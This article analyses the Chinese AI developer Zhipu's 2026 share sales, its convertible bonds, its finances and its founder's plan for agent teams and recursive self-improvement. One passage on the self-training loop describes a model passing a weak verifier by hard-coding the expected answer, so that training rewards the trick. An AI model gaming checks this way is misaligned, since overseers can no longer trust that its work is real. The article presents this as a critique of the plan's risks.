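# Zhipu's $5 billion fundraising of September 2026 and its founder's case for putting AI safety later

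## Zhipu, Tang Jie and the money raised before September 2026

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Outside China it operates as Z.ai. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed that name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026). In September 2026 Zhipu raised about $5 billion in Hong Kong, its third large fundraising of the year. That month its founder, Tang Jie, reportedly argued that safety is a lower priority until someone builds artificial general intelligence.

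Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed test for it and disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. Tang sets a very high standard in a letter to staff, quoted in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026), which describes AGI as the stage at which AI captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence". A machine could match any single person at office work and still fall well short of that standard.

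### A company from a Tsinghua laboratory

Tang founded Zhipu in June 2019 with Zhang Peng and Liu Debing. The three had met at the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Tang earned a doctorate in 2006 and then worked on AMiner, a search engine for academic research. According to the business magazine Caixin, Tang handles the technology as chief scientist, Zhang sells it as chief executive, and Liu manages the capital as chairman. Tang also directs Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center, according to DIGITIMES.

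Tang has no seat on the board, unlike Liu and Zhang, according to the list of directors in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). His formal power comes through shares. Under an agreement of April 2023, Tang, Liu, Zhang, two colleagues and three partnerships vote their holdings together, and in early July 2026 they owned just under 30% of the company.

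Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Zhipu committed to language models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It first took part in Wudao 2.0, a Chinese project to build a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then moved to smaller GLM models because training at that size cost too much and took too long. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters, buying used graphics chips from game developers to save money, and it released GLM-130B in August 2022. According to Caixin, Zhipu then chose to focus more on coding tools that carry out tasks and less on conversation.

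Zhipu publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them, and Zhipu cannot recall them afterwards. Press reports often call such open-weight models "open source". The company earns its money mostly by running the models on its own servers and charging customers for what they use through an API. Many customers would rather pay by the word than host the models themselves, because models of this size need expensive hardware. But these customers can leave at little cost if a rival publishes a better model.

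### State and private money, then a listing

For its first six years, Zhipu depended on private and state investors. It had completed ten funding rounds before a 2024 round valued it at $2.8 billion, according to Yicai's *China’s Zhipu AI Gets USD2.8 Billion Valuation After Latest Fundraiser*. Its backers included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi, a Beijing state fund and Prosperity7, an arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, which put in $400 million. Zhipu raised another 3 billion yuan ($420 million) in December 2024 (Cheng, 2024, *Chinese large model player Zhipu AI raises $420m*).

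Local governments supplied most of Zhipu's next funding. Investors linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai added 3 billion yuan between January and July 2025. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* cites an estimate that the company was then worth about 40 billion yuan, twice its value the previous December. Caixin (2025) put Zhipu's total fundraising at more than 10 billion yuan before the Shanghai investment, while DIGITIMES put it at more than 16 billion. Even the larger figure, about $2.2 billion, is little more than half of what Zhipu raised in a single share sale in July 2026.

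Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion. Zhipu was the first developer of large language models to go public anywhere, according to Lv's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (2026), and its shares closed their first day at HK$130.60. In February the banks used their option to sell extra shares, which lifted total proceeds after costs to HK$4.9 billion.

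### From HK$116 to HK$2,980

Five weeks later the share price had tripled. Zhipu released GLM-5, a model aimed at programming and agents, and on 12 February the shares rose 29% to close at HK$402, according to Lv (2026), in *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps, such as editing a file of code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Each step uses more of the model's output, so an agent can cost its user far more than a chat does.

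That demand showed in Zhipu's sales. Caixin attributes part of the rise from February to products built on OpenClaw, an AI agent. By March, API sales were running at an annual rate of 1.7 billion yuan, sixty times the rate a year earlier, even though Zhipu had raised its API prices by 83% during the quarter. On 28 May the shares touched HK$1,993, then a record, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026).

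The shares then lost nearly half their value in two weeks, falling below HK$1,100 by Friday 12 June. Two events that weekend reversed the fall. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, abruptly suspended access to its most capable systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an export control order that the US government had issued on national security grounds. Shortly afterwards, on Saturday 13 June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2. It could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, up from 200,000, and came with a coding subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. On Monday the shares rose 32.8% to HK$1,457, Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*.

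JPMorgan then raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu and predicted a profit in 2028, partly because the company had been able to withdraw its discounts. GLM-5.2 also ranked second worldwide on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Fable 5. Chang and Feng report in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion* that on Monday 22 June the shares rose as much as 42%, to HK$2,980, and closed at HK$2,410, which made Zhipu worth more than HK$1 trillion ($128 billion). That was roughly 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan.

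In *Zhipu share sale*, Dina (2026) attributed investors' interest mainly to Washington rather than to Zhipu's model, writing that they were betting on a geopolitical opening "that a foreign government handed Zhipu by accident". The timing of the US restriction fits, but GLM-5.2 arrived the same weekend, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. If Dina is right, part of the price depended on a restriction that the US government could lift at any time.

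### The July placement

Zhipu moved quickly to sell shares at these prices. At the annual meeting on 22 June, the day the price peaked, shareholders gave the board a general mandate to issue new shares worth up to 20% of the total without asking them again. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Zhipu was considering a share sale.

Eleven "cornerstone" investors in the January listing had agreed to a lock-up that required them to hold their shares for six months. It ended on 8 July, when they could sell 25.68 million of them. On 7 July, Zhipu said that institutions with nearly 70% of those shares meant to keep them, according to *又募资近400亿，上市大模型“募资之王”还是缺钱，股价已跳楼* (2026), a review of the company's fundraising by the Chinese financial news agency 财通社.

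On the morning of 9 July Zhipu announced a share placement, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) lists 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous day's close of HK$1,825. The sale raised HK$31.41 billion, or about $4 billion, roughly seven times the proceeds of the January offer. Because the price was so high, the new shares made up only 4.25% of the enlarged total, and the founders' bloc slipped from 29.8% to 28.6%.

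The shares climbed as much as 9% that morning, to HK$1,989 (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*), although news of a discounted share sale often pushes a price down.

Zhipu said it made the sale to cover the cost of research, computing and expansion, and disclosed that it had used over 93% of the January money by the end of June. It assigned 55% of the new funds to research and development, 15% to expansion and acquisitions, and 30% to working capital and general purposes. It named four research aims: models that can work through tasks of more than ten thousand steps, teams of agents that run around the clock, AI that trains other AI, and "rigorous safety governance". It gave a single percentage for all research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $4 billion it intended for safety.

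### The fall

The placement closed on 13 July, with the shares at HK$1,645. On 17 July they fell 28.5% to HK$1,107, and on the next trading day, 20 July, they fell another 19.6%.

The obvious trigger for the fall in Zhipu's share price was Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing developer Moonshot released in the early hours of 17 July. It had the same million-token capacity as GLM-5.2 and a similar emphasis on long programming jobs, and it took first place on the Code Arena list, where GLM-5.2 had come second. 虎嗅网's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, also cited pressure from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which had just raised 51 billion yuan from outside investors. It noted that technology shares were falling across the market that day, so Kimi K3 cannot account for the whole drop.

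张 (2026), a second Huxiu writer, argued in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* that the new model had only triggered the fall in Zhipu's share price. In 张's view, two beliefs had held the price up, and both were failing. The first was that Zhipu's sales would keep multiplying. According to a rumour on 17 July, API revenue was running at $1 billion a year, but the company had not confirmed this, and customers could now download a stronger model for free. The second belief was that Zhipu was scarce, one of very few language-model developers whose shares the public could buy.

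By mid-August the shares had partly recovered, and on 14 August Zhipu released GLM-5.3. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a finished base model is trained on tasks using the results of its attempts. Zhipu had used many more long tasks and much more time for this stage. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests complex jobs on a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the score on DeepSWE, a test of extended software engineering, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, according to IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu also said the model equalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 at reviewing code and finding security flaws. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks, promising to complete a safety evaluation and harden the model before publishing them.

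On 18 August Zhipu's shares fell more than 16% by midday and touched HK$1,000. 第一财经's *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌* (2026), from the Chinese edition of Yicai, gave several reasons: investors had wanted a bigger flagship model rather than an update, Zhipu charged far more than DeepSeek, and some buyers were waiting for the half-year results. It also said that listed AI developers would soon be less scarce, because OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public in the United States, and Moonshot and another Chinese developer, StepFun, were preparing to list in Hong Kong.

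Journalists offered these explanations after the event, and no one has measured how much each contributed. Shares in MiniMax, the other Chinese language-model developer on the Hong Kong exchange, fell 12% on the same morning and had lost 78% since March. This favours the scarcity argument over the complaints about GLM-5.3, because a disappointing update from Zhipu would hardly explain MiniMax's losses.

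Zhipu's shares closed at HK$793 on Friday 11 September, 73% below their June peak and half the July placement price, but still nearly seven times the listing price. According to 财通社, Zhipu had HK$20.4 billion of the placement money left at the end of August, after spending HK$10.96 billion of it and all the proceeds of the listing. It had told shareholders in July that the placement money would last until the end of 2027, but it spent more than a third in seven weeks. At that pace the rest would run out in early December, although some of the early spending may have been one-off, because Zhipu had earmarked part of the money for repaying loans used to secure computing power. Zhipu had yet to carry out a June plan, reported by Caixin (2026), to raise another 15 billion yuan through a listing in Shanghai.

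The July agreement also barred Zhipu from issuing more shares for 60 days after the sale closed, unless the placing agent consented. That period ended on 11 September. Zhipu signed its next placement agreement the following day, a Saturday, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026).

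## How the $5 billion was raised

Zhipu raised the money in September through two deals. It sold new shares to institutions for about $2 billion and borrowed about $3 billion through convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a fixed price. Either deal could have gone ahead without the other, according to 中金在线's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

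Zhipu launched both sales on Friday 11 September, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026), and published the terms on Sunday. At that point it had only agreed the terms, though some reports that day, including 吕's *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元* (2026), described the fundraising as complete. Zhipu issued the shares on Wednesday 16 September and the bonds on Friday 18 September, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026).

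### The share placement

A placement is quick because the company doesn't offer the shares to the public. It hires banks as placing agents, who contact fund managers and other institutions while the market is closed, agree a price and collect orders. The buyers usually want a discount because they are taking a large block of shares at once and the price may drop when everyone else hears of the sale.

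Zhipu's other shareholders had no vote on this one, because the general mandate from June covered it.

Zhipu sold 21.965 million new shares at HK$714 each. At least six investors bought them, all independent of the company, and none became a substantial shareholder. The sale raised HK$15.683 billion, or HK$15.664 billion after about HK$19 million in fees and expenses.

The discount cost existing shareholders far more than the fees did. The new shares were priced at HK$714, 9.96% below Friday's close of HK$793. The difference came to HK$79 a share, or HK$1.74 billion across the placement. Zhipu's shares had been falling all week, so the discount to the average close of the previous five trading days, HK$891.90, was larger, at 19.95%.

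In September, Zhipu sold 11% more shares than in July but received half as much money for them. At the July price of HK$1,588 a share, it could have raised that amount by selling fewer than 10 million shares.

Zhipu also promised not to raise more equity until 60 days after the placement closed, unless the joint placing agents agreed. The restriction ended in mid-November.

### The terms of the bonds

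The bonds have a total face value of 20.14 billion yuan, or almost exactly $3 billion. They pay no interest and fall due in September 2027. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* gives the date as 16 September, two days short of a year after Zhipu issued them. The bonds trade on the Vienna MTF, a market run by the Vienna Stock Exchange, and any shares that holders receive in exchange would trade in Hong Kong.

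Bond buyers paid 100.5% of face value and will get back 100%, so they lose half a yuan on every 100.5 yuan they lent, a yield of about minus 0.5%. *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds* (Dina, 2026) gives a range from minus 0.5% to zero, and the final price put the yield at the lower end, which was better for Zhipu. The company received $3,015.6 million, or $3,010.8 million after costs. At an unchanged exchange rate, it will owe $3,000.6 million, about $10 million less than it received after costs.

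The debt is denominated in yuan but paid in dollars. If the yuan rises by 5% against the dollar before September 2027, Zhipu will owe about $150 million more in dollars. But Zhipu keeps its accounts in yuan, so the exchange rate will barely change the debt recorded there.

Instead of taking repayment, bondholders can exchange their bonds for shares at an initial conversion price of HK$892.50. Zhipu and the Chinese press described this price as a premium, but the size of the premium depends on which share price it is compared with. It is 25% above the placement price, which was itself discounted, and 12.55% above Friday's close, but only 60 Hong Kong cents above the five-day average of HK$891.90. For the exchange to pay off, the shares therefore only had to return to about where they had traded that same week.

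Zhipu also has the right to repay the bonds early, in full but not in part, from 18 February 2027. It can do so if its shares have closed at or above HK$1,160, which is 130% of the conversion price, on 20 out of 30 trading days. At that price, holders would convert rather than accept repayment, because the shares they could claim would be worth 30% more. Zhipu would then be rid of the debt seven months early.

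### Why anyone lends at a loss

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can choose to exchange for shares at a set price. Zhipu's lenders wanted that option. They will exchange their bonds and share in the gain if the shares rise well above HK$892.50, or ask for their money back if the shares fall.

Buyers lose half a percent on the face value, give up a year's interest, and take the risk that Zhipu, which has heavy losses, cannot repay them.

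The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives a rough idea of what they received in return. Its main inputs are the current share price, the exchange price, the time left and the volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings in a year. With a share price of HK$793, one year left and an interest rate of zero, the right to buy one Zhipu share at HK$892.50 is worth about HK$90 if volatility is 40% and about HK$215 if it is 80%. HK$1 million of bonds carries the right to about 1,115 shares, so the option in those bonds would be worth between about HK$100,000 and HK$240,000.

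Volatility of 80% implies typical daily moves of about 5%, which is plausible for Zhipu after its falls in July. The option is probably worth less than the formula gives, because Zhipu can end it early and because trading around such a volatile share is expensive. But even the low figure equals 10% of the money lent, so the loan was not free despite its "zero interest". Zhipu saved cash by giving lenders a claim on its shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost if the price rises.

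Some commentators took the terms as a sign of confidence. 证券时报's *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026) called the combination of no interest and an issue price above face value an important signal. 龙's *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元，主要用于算力基础设施与模型研发* says the structure conveys an expectation about the long-term share price. The terms are weak evidence for either reading. An option is worth more when the share price swings widely, because its holder profits from rises and doesn't have to exercise it after falls. Investors might therefore pay well for an option on Zhipu just because its shares are volatile.

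Many buyers of convertible bonds also short sell the company's shares, which means they borrow some shares and sell them, planning to buy them back later. These buyers are not betting that the share price will rise. If it falls, they profit from the short sale and still expect full repayment of the bond. If it rises a lot, the bond gains more than the short sale loses.

Zhipu's terms were also common among Chinese companies. The journalist Leo Tang (2025) reported in *Chinese issuers sweet on zero-coupon convertible bonds* that, by October 2025, the year's five largest convertible bond deals in the Asia-Pacific region had all come from Chinese issuers and paid zero interest. In February 2026 Zijin Mining raised $1.5 billion with bonds that, like Zhipu's, were sold above face value and repayable at face value. The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised the banks, called Zijin the first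 mining company in the region to achieve a negative yield. In July a much smaller technology company, Shenzhen Xunce Technology, announced a deal with the same structure as Zhipu's at a fifteenth of the scale. It combined a share placement with 1.36 billion yuan of zero-interest convertible bonds, payable in dollars and due in 2027.

### Shares against bonds: a worked example

Suppose one investor puts HK$1 million into the placement, another puts HK$1 million into the bonds, and both hold until September 2027. The first receives about 1,401 shares. The second receives bonds with a face value of about HK$995,000, because of the 0.5% premium, and can exchange them for about 1,115 shares. The table assumes that exchange rates stay fixed and Zhipu repays in full, and it excludes dividends and trading costs.

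| Share price at maturity | Value of the placement shares | Value of the bonds | What the bondholder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$500 | HK$700,000 (−30%) | HK$995,000 (−0.5%) | Takes repayment |
| HK$714 | HK$1,000,000 (0%) | HK$995,000 (−0.5%) | Takes repayment |
| HK$892.50 | HK$1,250,000 (+25%) | HK$995,000 (−0.5%) | Either |
| HK$1,200 | HK$1,681,000 (+68%) | HK$1,338,000 (+34%) | Converts to shares |

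The placement investor does better than the bondholder at any share price above about HK$710. Between there and HK$892.50, the gap widens quickly because the shares gain value while the bond's value stays the same. Above HK$892.50 the bond rises too, but the bondholder has about a fifth fewer shares. But if the share price falls to HK$500, the bondholder loses HK$5,000, while the placement investor loses HK$300,000.

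At a share price of HK$1,200, Zhipu might call the bonds before maturity, because the price would be above the HK$1,160 threshold. If it did, the bondholder would convert early and hold shares, with no protection against a later fall.

The weakest assumption is that Zhipu will repay in full. The company has relied on selling shares for cash, so it is most likely to struggle to repay when its shares have collapsed, which is also when bondholders most need the repayment. The HK$995,000 in the first row is therefore a promise whose value depends on Zhipu's finances at the time.

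### How much existing shareholders give up

When a company issues new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Zhipu had about 465.6 million shares before the deal. The placement added 21.965 million, and full conversion of the bonds at the initial price would add another 26.365 million.

| | Total shares | New shares as part of the total | Founders' group | A holding that was 1% |
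|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 465.6 million | – | 28.58% | 1.000% |
| After the placement | 487.6 million | 4.50% | 27.29% | 0.955% |
| After full conversion as well | 514.0 million | 9.40% | 25.89% | 0.906% |

Press reports gave the bonds' share of the company as 5.36%, which is correct if the placement is excluded. Together, the new shares from the bonds and the placement make up 9.4% of the company. The founders' group would remain the largest shareholder, with just over a quarter.

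The placement raises Zhipu's net assets per share, though 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, warned that it would reduce both net assets and earnings per share. All the money Zhipu had raised from investors before September came to only about HK$120 a share, even before subtracting its losses, so selling new shares at HK$714 raises the average. Because Zhipu makes a loss, having more shares also reduces the loss per share. Existing shareholders do give up part of their vote and part of any future profit.

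If holders convert, the bonds will have been a cheaper way to issue shares than the placement. Zhipu would have had to sell about 33 million shares at HK$714 each to raise the bond money, while conversion would take 26.4 million. But Zhipu gets that better price only if its shares recover; otherwise it has to repay the money.

### The market's response

The shares fell as much as 10.5% on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the announcement, and closed down 9.1% at HK$721, Yicai Global reported. That was HK$7 above the placement price. On paper, the buyers had lost nearly all of their HK$79 discount to Friday's price two days before they received their shares.

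Yicai Global noted that share prices often dip after such announcements because the new shares dilute existing holdings. But the discount accounts for very little of the fall. It totalled HK$1.74 billion, which is less than HK$4 a share, or about half a percent, when spread over all the shares. Zhipu received the rest of the new shares' value in cash. The fall took HK$33.5 billion off the value of the existing shares, more than twice what the placement raised.

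Other explanations fit better, though none has been measured. 金融界 suggested that a placement price can anchor the market price, since other investors see little reason to pay much more than institutions just paid. Short selling by bond buyers may have added to the pressure on the shares. When the aluminium producer China Hongqiao sold 10.2 billion yuan of similar bonds in May, it also bought back some of its own shares, which Linklaters (2026) expected to help investors set up their initial hedges. A buyback can absorb some of the shares that bond investors want to sell, whereas Zhipu added to the supply by selling shares alongside its bonds.

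The previous sale had also gone badly for investors. Demand for the July placement had exceeded the shares on offer, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*, which cited Bloomberg, but its buyers were down 55% at the new placement price.

At HK$721, the shares were 19% below the conversion price. They would have to rise by almost 24% before a bondholder could gain from exchanging bonds for shares.

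### If the shares stay below HK$892.50

If the shares are still below the conversion price in September 2027, holders will want cash and Zhipu will have to find about $3 billion. At HK$950 a share, Zhipu could issue 26.4 million shares and owe nothing, but at HK$850 it would owe the full sum, even though the company would be worth only about a tenth less.

Zhipu could not repay this debt from its current business. It lost 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026). The debt is about 21 times that revenue.

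However, sales are growing very fast. 证券时报 reported that the API platform's annualized revenue reached $1.6 billion by the end of August, up from $1 billion in early July. This figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it reflects the latest month better than a full year. The platform's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, was 24.6% in the first half. At that margin, $1.6 billion of sales would leave about $400 million a year before research costs. Even if sales doubled, a year's gross profit would be well under a third of the repayment.

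Zhipu would have to repay the bonds from cash in the bank or money from new investors. At the end of August it still had HK$20.4 billion from the July placement, and the September deals added HK$39.3 billion. The total of nearly HK$60 billion ($7.6 billion) is more than twice the debt. But Zhipu spent the July money at about HK$1.6 billion a week, and at that rate the total would run out by late May 2027, almost four months before the bonds fall due. To keep enough for the repayment, Zhipu would have to draw on these funds at about 40% of that rate. It may well do so, since some of the early spending was probably one-off and income from customers covers part of its costs.

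Zhipu could also sell more shares to repay the bonds, though the lower the share price, the more this would dilute existing shareholders. It would need to issue about 33 million shares at HK$721 or 47 million at HK$500, compared with 26.4 million if the bondholders convert. Shareholders may have to approve the sale first. The June mandate allowed roughly 89 million new shares, and the two placements have used 42 million. If the conversion shares count against the same limit, about 21 million remain, which would raise only about HK$15 billion at HK$721. The board could ask for a new mandate at the 2027 annual meeting.

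A default looks unlikely as long as the shares trade near their September level. At HK$721 a share, the enlarged company was worth about HK$350 billion, fifteen times the debt, and a company in that position can normally refinance. The danger is a further collapse in the share price when investors have lost interest in AI companies. Zhipu's timetable leaves it exposed to that because, according to 龙, the company expects to have spent all the September proceeds, including the borrowed $3 billion, by 30 June 2028, little more than nine months after the bonds fall due.

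## What the money is for and what limits its use

Zhipu received about HK$39.3 billion after costs from the September deals and said in its filing how it would divide the money. The approximate sums below come from *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, an article on the filing by the Chinese technology site 量子位.

| Use | Share | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Next GLM models, self-training, and the computing to train and run models | 60% | HK$23.5 billion ($3 billion) |
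| Expansion, strategic investments and possible acquisitions | 15% | HK$5.9 billion ($750 million) |
| Capital structure, working capital and general purposes | 25% | HK$9.8 billion ($1.25 billion) |

Reuters described the 60% as money for next-generation models and the self-training system, but Zhipu also put its spending on computing under that heading. Dina wrote that the company had not disclosed how much would go to computing or what it planned to buy. Zhipu gave no separate figure for computing, but it did list the kinds of spending it had in mind: buying and renting computing power, adapting its software to different chips, linking chips into clusters, and developing its own software for running finished models. It named no supplier, type of chip or quantity.

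The other two headings are even looser. Zhipu may use the 15% to buy whole companies or minority stakes in them, if they work in or close to AI, have reliable customers and have operated steadily for at least two years. Its list of possible targets includes companies that own or run computing infrastructure, so some of this money could go to computing too. "Capital structure" usually means the balance between debt and shares, so Zhipu could use part of the 25% to repay loans.

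Neither account of the filing mentions safety as a use of the money. In July Zhipu had named safety governance among its research aims, and Tang promised in a letter to staff to put resources of around ten billion, presumably yuan, into explaining how models reach their decisions. Zhipu may still pay for that work from the September research or general budget, but the reported plan does not commit it to doing so.

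Zhipu still had about two-thirds of the money it raised in July when it sought more. It said that its business was moving faster than planned, so it was spending faster, and that new computing power takes time to bring into use after a contract is signed. It also called the current supply of good computing power relatively favourable.

### Long tasks and teams of agents

The research spending follows a plan that Tang announced on 11 July, two days after the July placement. In a letter to staff titled 巨浪已来 ("The great wave has come"), Tang called the two-year plan "Touch High". Its first three aims are for the models to handle long tasks, work in systems of cooperating agents and train themselves, and the fourth is safety. Tang wrote that Zhipu would not chase short-term revenue from applications.

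A long task is one a model must carry out over many steps without a person directing each one. Tang's example is designing a new cancer drug, which the model would break into thousands of smaller jobs. Tang also wants a new kind of memory so that a model can keep learning throughout a project.

Small error rates make such tasks very hard. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would finish a 10,000-step task about once in 22,000 attempts. At 99.99%, it would succeed 37% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes, however, does not need near-perfect steps. Zhipu's filing includes training models to divide up tasks, use tools, recover from errors and check their final results.

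Zhipu said in its half-year results that GLM-5.3 completes over 50% more coding jobs from start to finish than GLM-5.2 (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). According to 第一财经, Tang told investors on 31 August that the extra post-training behind this gain had taken one month. GLM-5.3 still fails most of the jobs in Terminal-Bench 3.0, where it scored 28.3, and those jobs are much shorter than designing a drug.

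The second aim is a group of agents that divide the work as a company's staff would. One might plan the work while others search for information, write code, test it, look for security flaws, allocate computing power and check the other agents' work. According to 字母榜's commentary on the letter, *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), Tang used to talk about companies with one person directing many AI systems and now expects some with no people at all.

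字母榜 argues that organising agents will be harder than adding more of them. Agents can duplicate work or misunderstand one another, and an agent that accepts another agent's error will build on it. Somebody or something has to decide who sets the goals, grants permissions and checks the results. GLM-5.3's test scores are a poor guide to whether Zhipu can solve this, because they measure how well an agent completes a set task rather than how well a large group of agents runs itself.

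### How self-training would work

Tang argued in the letter that good text written by people is running out, and that computing power can make up for the shortage if models produce the training material for their successors. Tang proposed a factory for synthetic data (data that models generate), contests between models, and a system that can rewrite its own code inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

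In September Zhipu gave a fuller definition. It will train the next generation of GLM in environments that the previous generation built, and it calls the resulting loop recursive self-improvement, the usual term for AI that does the research behind the next AI. A bug in a payroll program can serve as an example of how one round would go:

1. An agent finds the bug and turns it into a training environment, which contains the program, the tools for editing it and a description of what is wrong.
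2. The agent writes a verifier, a small program that checks whether someone has fixed the bug. It also tries the task itself to make sure that a solution exists.
3. The new model attempts the task many times. Training strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.
4. Zhipu's system filters the attempts by applying rules, running the code and asking other models to review it. People check a sample. The good examples become training data for later models.
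5. Models also help to improve the software that trains and runs them, for instance by speeding up the small programs that do calculations on each chip.
6. The improved model builds more varied and more complex tasks for its own successor.

The contests between models, known as self-play, supply more material. One model sets problems and answers them, and another looks for errors and gives a score. 字母榜 notes that this already works in programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can easily check the answer. Self-play may need as much computing power as before, or even more, but engineers no longer have to supervise each stage.

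The loop depends heavily on the verifier. If the check for the payroll bug tests only one employee's salary, a model can pass by writing that salary directly into the program. Training would then reward the trick, and later models would learn from the bad example. Review by a second model may not catch it, because models from the same family can share blind spots. This problem is worse in fields such as law or management, where no program can settle whether the work is good. (Self-improving systems also raise questions of control, which is partly why Tang's plan includes safety.)

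Tang describes a system rewriting its own code. The code that a language model could usefully rewrite is the software around it, such as the programs that run its training, because the model's abilities lie mostly in weights set by training, not in editable code. Zhipu's September description is more modest than the letter. In it, models "assist" with this software and help upgrade it gradually, and people still check samples of the data.

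量子位 wrote that Zhipu had published neither a model nor a paper on the full loop when it raised the money. Tang had told investors in August that the next model, GLM-6.0, would aim for self-improvement. GLM-5.3 supports one part of the idea, since more tasks and more reinforcement learning clearly improved an existing model. But this doesn't show that GLM can build good tasks by itself, or that the gains would stay as large from one generation to the next.

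Some observers doubted the motive behind the plan. 虎嗅网's *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026) points out that Tang's letter barely mentioned coding, the business that had driven up Zhipu's value, and argues that he wanted investors to value Zhipu on its promise as an AGI company rather than on its revenue as a software company. The timing fits, because MiniMax's shares had just collapsed. But the plan may also have been sincere, since Zhipu later directed most of its new money to research and computing. It also kept promoting its revenue growth to investors. In September it raised its forecast for annual recurring revenue, and its shares rose 5.9% on the 16th and 2.8% on the 17th, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026).

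### How Zhipu earns money from free models

Until last year Zhipu made most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. That work brought in 84.8% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and only 13.5% a year later. API sales grew from 29 million yuan to 825 million over the same period and now make up 86.5% of revenue.

Customers pay Zhipu for a model they could download because running it themselves often costs more. Even GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu's cheaper model, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, so the model typically needs several specialised chips to run. A company that keeps those chips busy for two hours a day pays twelve times as much per answer as one that keeps them busy around the clock. Zhipu can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from many customers.

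Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use the model commercially, so other companies, such as cloud providers, can sell access to it without paying Zhipu. Zhipu has tried to keep customers by launching ZCode 3.0, a programming tool that works only with GLM-5.2, on the day it released the model, and by selling monthly coding subscriptions. 李 reports that the company says it is moving from selling models to selling usage, then subscriptions, and eventually finished tasks.

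Zhipu's price advantage is smaller per task than per token. Ali Ghodsi, a co-founder of the American data company Databricks, had more than 3,000 engineers do the same work with GLM-5.2 and with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. According to 字母榜, the results were similar, and the average task cost $1.28 with GLM and $1.94 with Opus. GLM was only about a third cheaper per task, even though its price per token is about a tenth of Opus's. It probably used many more tokens to do the same work.

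Zhipu's average API price nevertheless roughly doubled between January and the end of August, while use grew more than fortyfold. The company says it also cut the cost of producing each token by about 80%. The API business's gross margin rose from −0.4% in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026. If Zhipu had been breaking even on each token in January, the higher price and lower cost would have lifted the margin to about 90%. The 24.6% figure covers the whole half-year, including months before these changes took full effect, and Zhipu may have started the year selling at a loss.

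Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors that the price of any given level of ability will keep falling, and that only models that can do new kinds of work will sell at high prices. If Liu is right, Zhipu has to keep spending on research just to keep its prices from falling.

### Spending against income

Research already costs far more than the business earns. The table sets out the main figures, in millions of yuan.

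| | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| Research spending | 3,180 | about 1,600 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |

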